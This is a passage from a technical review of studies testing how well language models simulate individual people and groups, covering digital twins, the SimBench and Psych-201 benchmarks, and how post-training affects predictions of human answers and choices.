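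The twins look better when compared with ordinary statistical methods. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard program for building boosted decision trees, on some participants' answers to each new question and used it to predict everyone else's. Both methods had the same 500 earlier answers, but GPT-4.1 saw nobody's answers to the new question. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Twins therefore give useful information about how people differ to a researcher who can't run the study, but add little for one who can afford a few hundred participants.

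XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the 500 answers contain limited information about the new outcomes, which would limit how much a better language model could help. This seems likely, though 650 people is a small sample for a model with hundreds of inputs, and XGBoost might have found more information in the answers with a larger one.

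### Other chat models and two behaviour models

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Several rounds of general progress in chat models therefore brought no measurable gain on this task. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

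Peng and colleagues also tried two behaviour models. One was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's original 500 answers, which taught it to fill in a whole questionnaire consistently for one person. It did no better than ordinary GPT-4.1 on the new studies and was worse at following instructions about answer format. The other was Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments. It was more accurate than the Llama model it was built from but less accurate than GPT-4.1. The researchers point out that Centaur was trained on single questions without descriptions of people, so their test may not have suited it.

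Fine-tuning did help in Park and colleagues' study, probably because their model had trained on answers to the questions it was predicting. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had seen no answers to the new questions. If this explains the difference, fine-tuning on a few thousand people teaches a model a lot about the questions it trains on but not much about people in general.

### Whose twins were least accurate, and on what

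Twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people who were not moderate in their politics or religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model's training text represents some groups better than others. The narrow spread of the twins' answers could also explain part of the pattern, since a simulator that rarely gives extreme answers will be furthest from the people who often do. The researchers could not adjust for how consistently each group answers, which differed between groups in Park's study.

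Correlation was higher for personality, social questions such as how people handle conflict, and questions about how people interact with technology. It was lower for politics, questions with a socially desirable answer, and questions that asked participants to judge something as good or bad. The political result is based on only 12 outcomes. In one of the studies, twins of liberals supported regulation of company fees more strongly than the liberals themselves did, so GPT-4.1 seems to have relied too heavily on the ideology label.

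The twins' answers also showed too much knowledge and were too favourable to technology. Compared with people, the twins did much better on factual questions about fees and rated online advertising as less of an invasion of privacy. In a market-research test, *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) similarly found that written answers from two different models showed more deliberate reasoning than those of the people they simulated.

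The twins made a different kind of error on famous experiments. People tend to stick with the default option, and a well-known study found this for organ donation. Peng and colleagues' participants showed this effect for a green energy plan but not for organ donation. The twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy. GPT-4.1 had probably learned the published result in training, which would make twins look better on old experiments than they are on new ones.

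### How much the set-up changes the score

Peng and colleagues' results could understate how well twins perform if the set-up was poor, but they tested some alternatives. Setting the temperature (how randomly the software picks each token) to zero raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752. Replacing the 500 answers with a summary a tenth as long made no significant difference.

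Wang and colleagues found larger effects in their September 2026 study of reliability. In one task, models predicted which of nine parties German survey respondents felt closest to, given 100 other facts about each person. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for three sizes of the same Qwen3 model. The first column is for a prompt that tells the model to take on the role of the respondent, and the second is for a prompt that asks for the respondent's most likely answer. The third is for the role-play prompt with the temperature raised from zero to 0.6.

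| Model | Role-play | Prediction | Role-play, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.9 | 37.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.3 | 42.8 | 38.2 |

The choice of model affects accuracy most, but rewording the prompt raised it by up to five points. Wang and colleagues ran 18 comparisons with different amounts of information, and in 16 of them, asking the model to predict a person's answers was more accurate than asking it to role-play that person. Peng and colleagues used a role-play prompt, which may have lowered their accuracy. Changing the temperature improved accuracy for the smallest model and reduced it for the largest, so there is no single setting to recommend for all models.

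The best model also depends on the question. When given no information about respondents, Qwen3-235B came closest of the eleven models to the real spread of party preferences but was among the worst on attitudes to immigration. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* similarly found that the set-ups that ranked participants well were generally not the ones that matched the spread of answers.

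How researchers collect the answers can also matter. Peng and colleagues collected single answers instead of the probabilities that gave Chen and colleagues a much better match to the population. They also put each survey into one prompt instead of asking one question at a time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a single long prompt may reduce a model's attention to each question. These choices are unlikely to explain the difference between a correlation of 0.2 and one of 0.8, but a change of a few points can decide whether twins predict better than demographics.

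### The case for richer data

The main defence of digital twins is that they need better information about each person. Park and colleagues make this case in the current version of their study, using Claude Opus 5.5. They list eight ways simulated samples differ from real ones, including several that Peng and colleagues had found, such as wrong averages and too little variety. Adding interviews and survey answers to demographics removed about half of the typical difference. It also removed 50% of the error in averages, which extra data had not reduced at all in the Columbia test. It did not make simulated choices in the economic games less rational.

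Their correlations were also far higher. On survey questions with graded answers, the simulations' answers correlated with the participants' at 0.64, compared with 0.76 when the participants retook the survey themselves. The 0.64 is an estimate of the correlation for the attitudes underlying the answers. Such estimates are usually higher than plain correlations, but that can't account for the whole difference from 0.2.

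The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, since the Columbia twins already had 500 answers each. The studies also differed in how closely the information matched the questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, along with an interview covering many of the same topics. Peng and colleagues had to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations from personality tests and puzzles. In Wang and colleagues' data, which facts the model received mattered more than how many, as the most informative fifth of the facts about a person contained about half of the predictive information. Opus 5.5 is also a much newer model than GPT-4.1, and running it on the public Columbia data would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

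Richer data does help somewhat with new questions. In the market-research test, fuller descriptions made the twins' ratings of advertising more accurate than demographics did. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing and then asked how they would respond if circumstances changed. Giving GPT-4o the interviews raised its accuracy in predicting these responses from 40% to 63%. But further rounds of interviewing did not reliably improve accuracy, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 62% to 59%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 69%, while the participants agreed with themselves 86% of the time.

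The hardest part was predicting whether someone would change their mind at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about this only 49% of the time. When it predicted a change, it got the direction right in 89% of cases. Personal details do not help in psychology experiments, where the task often matters more than the person's background (see the section on Psych-201).

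## SimBench: predicting how groups answer

Someone who only wants to know how a group's answers will divide can describe the group to a model and ask for percentages, without using digital twins. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) tested 45 models on this task with questions from 20 existing datasets. Chat models got the best scores, and models with more general knowledge tended to do better. But turning a base model into an assistant made it worse on questions that divide people.

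### Twenty datasets in one format

Several of the datasets are large opinion surveys from Europe, Africa, Latin America and the US. In others, people chose between gambling machines, decided whom a self-driving car should hit, rated jokes, answered general-knowledge questions or described their own personalities. Participants came from more than 130 countries, and only 28% of the data is from the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand.

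Hu and colleagues turned all the data into single multiple-choice questions and calculated the share of people who chose each option. This format leaves out conversations, decisions with several steps and changes of opinion over time. The questions are also all in English, even those from surveys that people answered in other languages.

The researchers then paired each question with a short description of the people who had answered it, such as "You are an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker from the United States." This gave them nearly 11 million combinations of question and group, from which they selected two sets:

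- **SimBenchPop** has 7,167 cases, with up to 500 from each dataset, and covers everyone who answered the question.
- **SimBenchGrouped** has 6,343 cases from five opinion surveys, and covers people who share one characteristic, such as an age bracket or a religion.

The same five surveys also supply 2,500 cases in SimBenchPop, so they make up about two-thirds of the whole test.

Hu and colleagues asked the assistants to write down a percentage for each option. For base models, they used the probability the model assigned to each option's letter. They also tried this with the assistants, but it gave much lower scores, many far below zero.

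### How the score works

The score starts from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |P_k - Q_k|$$

It is the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human ones. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options. The score then compares the model's prediction $Q$ with an even guess $U$, which gives every option the same share:

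$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and anything worse than an even guess scores below 0.

One real question in the test asks Americans to describe their household's financial situation. The percentages below are invented.

| Answer | People | Model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live comfortably | 30% | 22% | 20% |
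| Meet basic expenses with a little left over | 35% | 40% | 20% |
| Just meet basic expenses | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| Don't have enough for basic expenses | 12% | 10% | 20% |
| Refused to answer | 1% | 1% | 20% |

The model's differences add up to 20 points, so its distance is 0.10. The even guess has a distance of 0.27, and the model therefore scores $100(1 - 0.10/0.27) = 63$.

An even guess can be very easy to beat. In this example, a simulator that gives 25% to each of the four real answers and 0% to "refused" would score 41, using only the fact that few people refuse to answer surveys.

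The formula fails when people split exactly evenly, because it then divides by zero. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average distance of an even guess across the whole dataset. If that average were 0.30, the model in the example would score 67 instead of 63. An even guess therefore scores 0 only on average, and it scores 100 on a question that splits people evenly.

The score does not show whether a prediction is too cautious or too confident. If people split 80/20, predictions of 62/38 and 98/2 both score 40 under the basic formula. Hu and colleagues write that the best model's predictions are closer to an even guess than to the human answers, but that claim doesn't follow from the model's score.

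A simulator also can't score 100 in practice, because some datasets have very few answers per question. In one, where people guess which numbers a program will produce, each question has about ten answers. If a population is evenly divided on a yes/no question, a simulator that correctly predicts 50% will still differ from the answers of ten people by 12 percentage points on average. Hu and colleagues don't estimate how high a perfect simulator would score.

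### Scores, size and thinking time

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored highest, at 40.80. GPT-4.1, which was used for the Columbia twins, scored 34.55, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.52. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even guess. Claude's average distance from the human answers was 0.191, which means about 19 in every 100 of its simulated answers would have to change to match the human ones. The average distance for an even guess was 0.348.

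Larger models generally did better. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in a model's size adds about the same number of points to its score. The assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 fit this well. They scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion, a gain of roughly 16 to 18 points per tenfold increase.

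The trend is much weaker among base models, as these scores show:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |

Post-training lowered the scores of the smallest models tested and raised those of the larger ones, possibly because an assistant has to turn what it has learned about people into sensible percentages, which small models do badly. The base version of Llama did slightly worse at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. A higher average score doesn't mean that a larger model reproduces every human tendency better (see the section on human error).

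Having models reason more before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it reasoned before answering, while the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned for longer. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.55 to 33.11, and the same instruction barely changed DeepSeek-V3's. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning is a poor way to predict answers people give by instinct. But the changes are small and go in both directions, so they are better evidence that reasoning doesn't help than that it does harm.

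The kind of question mattered more. The best models scored about 60 on American opinion polls but lower on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. On jokes, conspiracy theories and a test of Machiavellian attitudes, leading models often did worse than guessing that people split evenly among the options. Hu and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which may stop assistants from taking on unpleasant or unusual views.

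That explanation doesn't fit jokes very well, and the scoring may account for some of the other low scores. In a regression that adjusts for the model and for how divided people were, predictions about jokes were 0.11 further from the human answers than predictions about African opinion surveys. Predictions about conspiracy theories were slightly closer than those for the surveys. This suggests scores on conspiracy theories are low partly because an even guess does fairly well there.

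### Where people agree and where they divide

To study the effect of post-training, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They measured how divided people were on each question by the normalised entropy of the answers. For $K$ options with shares $p_k$, this is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly among all the options.

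Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, and turned into a loss above an entropy of about 0.8. On a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. If the average pattern holds for such questions, post-training makes predictions worse whenever the majority is smaller than about three-quarters.

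Hu and colleagues explain this by what the two kinds of training penalise. Training a base model minimises a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which $p$ is the distribution of human text and $q$ is the model's:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The penalty becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write, so the model learns to give some probability to everything they write. Training on human ratings minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D(q\,\|\,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a distribution that favours highly rated answers. Dropping a less favoured answer then adds only a small penalty. With a target split of 60/40, for example, a model that always gives the majority answer has an infinite penalty under the first formula but only 0.51 under the second.

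This is a plausible reason for an assistant's own answers to be narrow. It explains the SimBench results less well, because SimBench scores the percentages an assistant gives for other people's answers. An assistant that always gives the same answer could still predict that the public is split.

### Separating the help from the harm

On average, post-training helped more than it hurt. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the effect of narrower predictions from everything else that post-training changes. They fitted two equations:

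$$M = aX + \text{controls}$$

$$Y = c'X + bM + \text{controls}$$

Here $X$ is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model, $M$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, and $Y$ is its score. The controls are how divided people were, the dataset and the model family. The analysis then has four steps:

1. Post-training made predictions narrower, lowering their entropy by 0.11 ($a = -0.11$).
2. Among models of the same kind, predictions with more entropy scored higher, at a rate of 15.60 points per unit ($b = 15.60$).
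3. Multiplying $a$ by $b$ gives the cost of narrower predictions, which is 1.74 points before rounding.
4. The rest of the effect of post-training was a gain of 6.46 points ($c'$), which leaves a net gain of 4.72.

Hu and colleagues think the 6.46 points probably come from better instruction following, but they did not measure this. The figure includes the effect of every difference between assistants and base models except entropy. For example, assistants wrote down percentages, while the researchers read base models' probabilities. Assistants did so badly when the researchers read their probabilities instead that this difference in method could account for much of the gain.

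The analysis also assumes that extra entropy has the same effect on every question. A broad prediction should help when people are divided and hurt when they agree, so the 1.74 points are an average of two opposite effects.

The base models' advantage on questions where opinion is divided may not reflect much knowledge either, because a model with no information about people will do well on those questions if it gives every answer the same probability.

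### Asking both kinds of model in both ways

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in method by testing both base and post-trained models in both ways. It used 59 questions about economic inequality from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans. In one test, each model wrote 100 free-text replies to each question, as if from 100 respondents, and another model matched each reply to an answer option. In the other, each model estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers. Lower is better, and guessing an equal percentage for every option scores 0.271.

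| Model | Base, separate replies | Post-trained, separate replies | Base, percentages | Post-trained, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When the models gave separate replies, post-training made every model much worse than an even guess. The assistants kept giving similar answers, and their wording was 8 to 14 times more repetitive than the base models'. When they gave percentages, post-training helped the two larger models and made little difference to the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier chat model from early 2026, had a distance of 0.142 when asked for percentages.

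With separate replies, the base models were only about as accurate on this measure as an even guess. They did clearly better than an even guess on the Wasserstein distance, at 0.42 to 0.46 against 0.58, because their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones.

So whether post-training harms a simulator depends largely on how a researcher uses it. The harm is severe when an assistant answers as one person at a time, but small or absent when it estimates the whole distribution. Chen and colleagues also got much better distributions from chat models by asking for percentages. Simulating a conversation or an interview requires separate replies, though, so the narrower range of answers matters there. The Psych-201 section covers how post-training affects predictions of individual choices.

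SimBench also includes a small comparison between chat models and behaviour models. The behaviour model Centaur scored 8.5, which was better than the Llama base model it came from (1.2) but only about half the score of the Llama assistant of the same size (16.6). Among smaller models, the behaviour model did better. Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, scored 14.5, while a smaller Llama assistant scored −0.2. Hu and colleagues found that the behaviour models did best on questions that divided people and the assistants did best on questions where people agreed, so a model that combined both kinds of training might do better than either.

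### Religious and political groups

Hu and colleagues compared five leading models' scores for particular groups with their scores for the general population on the same questions. All five did worse on the groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average, depending on the model.

| Characteristic that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political party or ideology | −5.0 |
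| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These losses are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most. The models may still have learned something about religious people. The most likely reason for the pattern is that men and women usually answer much like the whole population, so a model can predict either group without any information specific to it. Predicting people who attend religious services every week requires information about how religious practice changes their answers.

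Exaggeration may make this worse. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, assistants answering as Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and other groups made the differences between groups about twice as large as they were, while base models made them about 30% too small. But these results come from separate replies, and assistants may exaggerate less when they write percentages.

### The link with general knowledge

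Hu and colleagues also compared eight models' SimBench scores with their results on five well-known tests. The correlation was 0.939 with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects, and 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It was 0.79 with a test of instruction following, 0.71 with users' ratings of chatbots, and 0.48 with competition mathematics.

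This is evidence against any simple claim that more capable models simulate people less well, because the correlations would then be negative. It also makes sense, because knowing how Slovaks feel about their government is a kind of general knowledge.

These correlations come from only eight models, though. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.99 for the MMLU-Pro correlation, so the link is probably real but its strength is uncertain. For mathematics, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, which is too wide to show that mathematical ability matters less than knowledge. Larger models also tend to do better on both SimBench and MMLU-Pro, so the correlation can't show that greater knowledge causes higher SimBench scores.

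The finding contradicts only part of Park's argument for specially trained models. It is about how general-purpose models differ from each other, so a model trained on human behaviour could still beat all of them. It also applies only to groups, and newer chat models did not significantly improve the Columbia twins' predictions of individuals.

### Newer models and newer polls

The models in SimBench are now well behind the frontier. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 newer ones in November 2026 on 961 survey questions, of which 940 came from SimBench. They measured accuracy in "respondents": a simulator is worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of $r$ people. If $V$ is the average variance of a single person's answer and $G$ is the simulator's average squared error, then

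$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 predicted groups' answers as accurately as a sample of 23.2 respondents would, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched a sample of 20.7. A sample of 23 people is typically off by about ten points on a question that splits the public 60/40. The five small open models matched only 6 to 8 respondents, and guessing that every answer was equally common matched 4.4. For questions asked in more than one place, Bang and colleagues matched 10 respondents by using the real answer from another country or population as the prediction.

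These figures don't convert into SimBench scores. Fable's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was about 56% smaller than the error from guessing that every answer is equally common. That looks better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SimBench score of 40.80, but Fable's figure gives more weight to large errors and covers only surveys, on which the older models also did best.

Still, one OpenAI model improved on the same test over three successive versions. GPT-5.6 Sol was worth 14.2 respondents, GPT-6 Sol 15.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol 20.3. General progress therefore seems to make chat models better at predicting how groups answer surveys.

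Some of this accuracy could come from memory, because the survey results were public before the companies trained their models. Hu and colleagues think memorisation had little effect on SimBench, because most of the data is in archives in specialised file formats and no model scores close to 100. But survey organisations also publish percentages in ordinary reports, and a model could remember some of them without getting a perfect score. Bang and colleagues found a likely case of memorisation in 21 questions from the General Social Survey, which SimBench leaves out for licensing reasons. Fable was worth 345 respondents on those questions, compared with 13 to 79 on the other surveys.

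To rule out memorised answers, Bang and colleagues also used 250 questions from polls that took place in October and November 2026, after the companies had trained all 16 models. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and Fable was worth 49 respondents. That was higher than on the older questions because most of the new polls came from the US and Western Europe, where all the models are more accurate. On the older surveys from Africa and Latin America, Fable was worth only 17.

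On weekly American polls, Fable's predictions were worth 31 respondents, rising to about 50 when its prompt included the results of half the survey's other questions. Combining all 16 models was worth 25 respondents on the older questions, barely more than Fable alone, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. When Fable was wrong by more than five points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that a prediction is right.

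## Psych-201: what training into an assistant does to predictions of behaviour

SimBench found that post-training had mixed effects on predictions about groups. In May 2026, Marcel Binz and colleagues published *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, together with a dataset called Psych-201. They tested how well models predict individual people's choices in psychology experiments, and found that base models do better than the assistants made from them. The difference is small on average but very consistent, and overconfidence alone doesn't explain it.

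### Whole sessions written out as text

Binz and colleagues used social media to ask researchers for data from their experiments, converted to text. The resulting dataset has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, including all of Psych-101, the earlier dataset used to train Centaur. The tasks include gambling games, memory tests, moral dilemmas, judgements about grammar and spotting phishing emails.

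Each record is one participant's whole session. In one example, the instructions are to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't, and the transcript then lists each word and the key the person pressed. This participant rejected "descentmajor", "bunkpunk" and the real word "seaplane", then accepted "bloodshed". A model that confidently predicts E for "seaplane" gets a heavy penalty, because the task is to predict the person's answer rather than the correct one.

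The model reads the transcript from the beginning. At each response, the researchers record the probability the model gives to what the person did. The model then sees the real response and continues, so by the tenth word it can use the person's nine earlier answers. The score is the average negative log-likelihood of the responses, excluding the instructions and the words themselves.

### Base models against their own assistants

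The main comparison used three families of open models: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. Binz and colleagues compared each base model with versions that its developers had post-trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. Since each of these versions was built from the base model it was compared with, any difference between them comes from post-training.

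Negative log-likelihoods vary a lot between experiments, partly because some tasks offer more options than others. To put them on a common scale, the researchers calculated Cohen's $d$ for each experiment and averaged the results. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{post-trained}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{base}}}{s}$$

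A positive value means that post-training made predictions worse. The average was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for vision, and the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so all three averages are below the threshold for a small effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model is worse than a randomly chosen one from the base model 54% of the time. If the standard deviation in an experiment were 0.3, a $d$ of 0.11 would be a difference of 0.033 in negative log-likelihood, which means the assistant would give the typical response a probability about 3% lower than the base model does (for example, 0.485 instead of 0.5).

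Cohen's $d$ can make a reliable difference look small, though. Some participants answer almost at random and are hard for any model to predict. If the standard deviation includes this variation in how predictable people are, $d$ is smaller even though the difference between the models is just as consistent. Binz and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated the standard deviation across people or across responses.

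The best model overall was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with an average of 1.557. This is equivalent to giving every response a probability of about 21%. That probability is low partly because some of the tasks let people type any word that comes to mind.

The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Binz and colleagues left the template out of their main test because all the models did better without it. Adding it made the instruction-tuned models worse, especially in the Qwen3 family.

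### A gap that grows with each generation

Binz and colleagues also compared four generations of Qwen models. The base models got better at predicting people with each generation, but the average cost of instruction tuning grew:

| Generation | Average $d$ for instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Newer assistants could still predict people better than older ones while falling further behind their base models, if the base models are improving faster. The trend also comes only from Alibaba's models, and Alibaba may have changed its post-training in ways that other companies didn't.

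The growing gap may explain why some earlier researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) concluded that training on human feedback brought models closer to human behaviour. Two of them, Binz and Eric Schulz, later led the Psych-201 study. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, by Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, compared three versions of GPT-3 on language tasks, including subject–verb agreement and whether sentences sound acceptable. Language tasks are now among those where post-training harms predictions most. Early post-training may have mostly taught models to do the task they were given, while later post-training also pushed them towards correct answers. This is only a guess, because the studies used different measures as well as different models.

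### Where the damage is greatest

Post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, most of all in psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language) and reasoning. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports an average gap of 0.18 in psycholinguistics, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games.

Binz and colleagues suggest a different reason for each of the first two. Base models are models of human language, so they should do especially well on language tasks, and any further training towards another goal will tend to make them worse at those tasks. In reasoning tasks, people rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes. A base model can pick these up from human text, but training that rewards correct answers may remove them.

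The small gap in economic games is surprising because *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a very large one in games with several rounds. The researchers compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions. People bargained over a sum of money, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or repeatedly played simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For each pair, the researchers checked which model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions, leaving out pairs in which neither model predicted much. They then repeated the test on games played only once and on choices between lotteries.

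| Decisions | Pairs in which the base model did better | Pairs in which the post-trained model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| First round of negotiation | 33 | 39 |
| First round of persuasion | 23 | 30 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

These differences were often large. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with human decisions in bargaining was typically 0.36 higher than that of the version trained into an assistant.

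Shapira and colleagues think post-training teaches models how people ought to behave. This improves predictions for one-shot games, where people roughly follow game theory (their choices correlate at 0.62 with the game-theoretic solution), but worsens them once players start to retaliate, bluff or build a reputation. They also argue that post-training can't simply have destroyed the models' knowledge of people, because the post-trained models would then have done worse everywhere.

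Part of these results may have a simpler explanation. A base model learns to continue whatever pattern a text has set up, so it may make better use of a player's earlier moves than a post-trained model does. The post-trained models' lead in the first round, when there are no earlier moves, fits this explanation as well as the paper's. This explanation would also apply to Psych-201, where almost every response follows a long record of earlier ones.

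The two studies' results may be compatible. Psych-201's economic games include both kinds of data that Shapira and colleagues used: the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a large set of one-shot games. If post-training worsens predictions for one kind and improves them for the other, its average effect across economic games will be close to zero.

### Are assistants just too certain?

Binz and colleagues also measured accuracy, to test whether post-training had only made the models more certain. In the tram example, the overconfident model had a much worse negative log-likelihood than the well-calibrated one, but it was just as accurate when both gave their more likely answer. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) explains that lowering a model's temperature likewise makes its probabilities more extreme without changing which answer is most likely. If post-training only made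 models more certain, assistants should predict people's most likely choices as accurately as base models do.

On the experiments with a fixed set of options, the post-trained models were also less accurate than their base models, in all three families and at every size. Post-training must therefore have changed which option the models give the highest probability, so that it matches people's choices less often.

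This rules out certainty as the only cause, which is all that Binz and colleagues claim, but certainty could still account for much of the gap. Fitting the best temperature for each model and then comparing the negative log-likelihoods again would show how much, but they don't report doing this.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) similarly tests whether a model's probabilities match the share of students who choose each answer, using about 1,050 multiple-choice questions from school and English-language exams. Large assistants were far too certain, and fitting a temperature brought them closer to the students. After this correction, instruction-tuned models matched the students slightly better than base models did.

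So on exam questions, correcting a model's overconfidence can remove the disadvantage of post-training. But many students know the right answers to these questions, so an assistant should do well here. Säuberli and colleagues also fitted the temperatures to the same student answers they used for scoring, which makes their results a best case. Even then, hardly any model clearly beat a rule that gives the correct answer the same fixed probability on every question.

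### Behaving like a person and predicting one

*Should we train LLMs to be human*, an online response to the Psych-201 study, asks whether models that behave less like people are also worse at understanding them. This is hard to tell from the transcripts because they address the participant as "you". An assistant might treat the instructions as addressed to it and try to give the correct answers rather than predict the participant's, even if it has learned that people make mistakes on the task.

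If so, telling the assistant to predict what a human would do should help, but it didn't when Shapira and colleagues tried it in the bargaining and negotiation games. With that instruction, base models won 105 comparisons and lost 3, compared with 101 wins and 5 losses under the standard prompt. Telling the models to act selfishly, emotionally or naively didn't help either. Assistants may need the instruction to predict a human more in reasoning and language tasks, where they are more strongly drawn to the right answer. For surveys, Wang and colleagues found that asking for a prediction usually works better than role-play.

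### Reasoning models that had no chance to reason

The reasoning models had the largest average gap, 0.14, but the test gave them no opportunity to reason. It measured the probabilities they assigned to each response directly after the text that prompted it. The gap is therefore the effect of reasoning training on a model's immediate guesses.

Letting models reason first doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026), reasoning before predicting choices from Psych-101 raised Qwen3-8B's negative log-likelihood from 0.680 to 1.009, and the larger Qwen3-14B's from 0.672 to 0.953. The measure may exaggerate this large deterioration. A chain of reasoning usually ends by settling on one answer, so the model then gives the other options very little probability, and negative log-likelihood penalises this heavily when the person chose one of them.

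Other measures show smaller effects:

- *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that thinking changed the accuracy of predicted survey answers by at most two percentage points in either direction. It did make the spread of answers more realistic, but took between 3 and 21 times as long.
- *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports little or no consistent benefit when Qwen models used long interaction histories to simulate users.
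- In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which covers experiments on business operations, step-by-step prompting often brought the models' average decisions closer to people's.

Reasoning may therefore help models predict the average and variety of people's behaviour in some tasks, but there is little sign that it helps them predict what a particular person will do.

### What this means for frontier chat models

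Nobody outside the companies can run this test on Claude, GPT or Gemini. It requires the base model, which the companies don't release. It also requires the probability that the model assigns to each response in a text someone else wrote, which their public services generally don't provide. Psych-201 and the study by Shapira and colleagues both use only open models.

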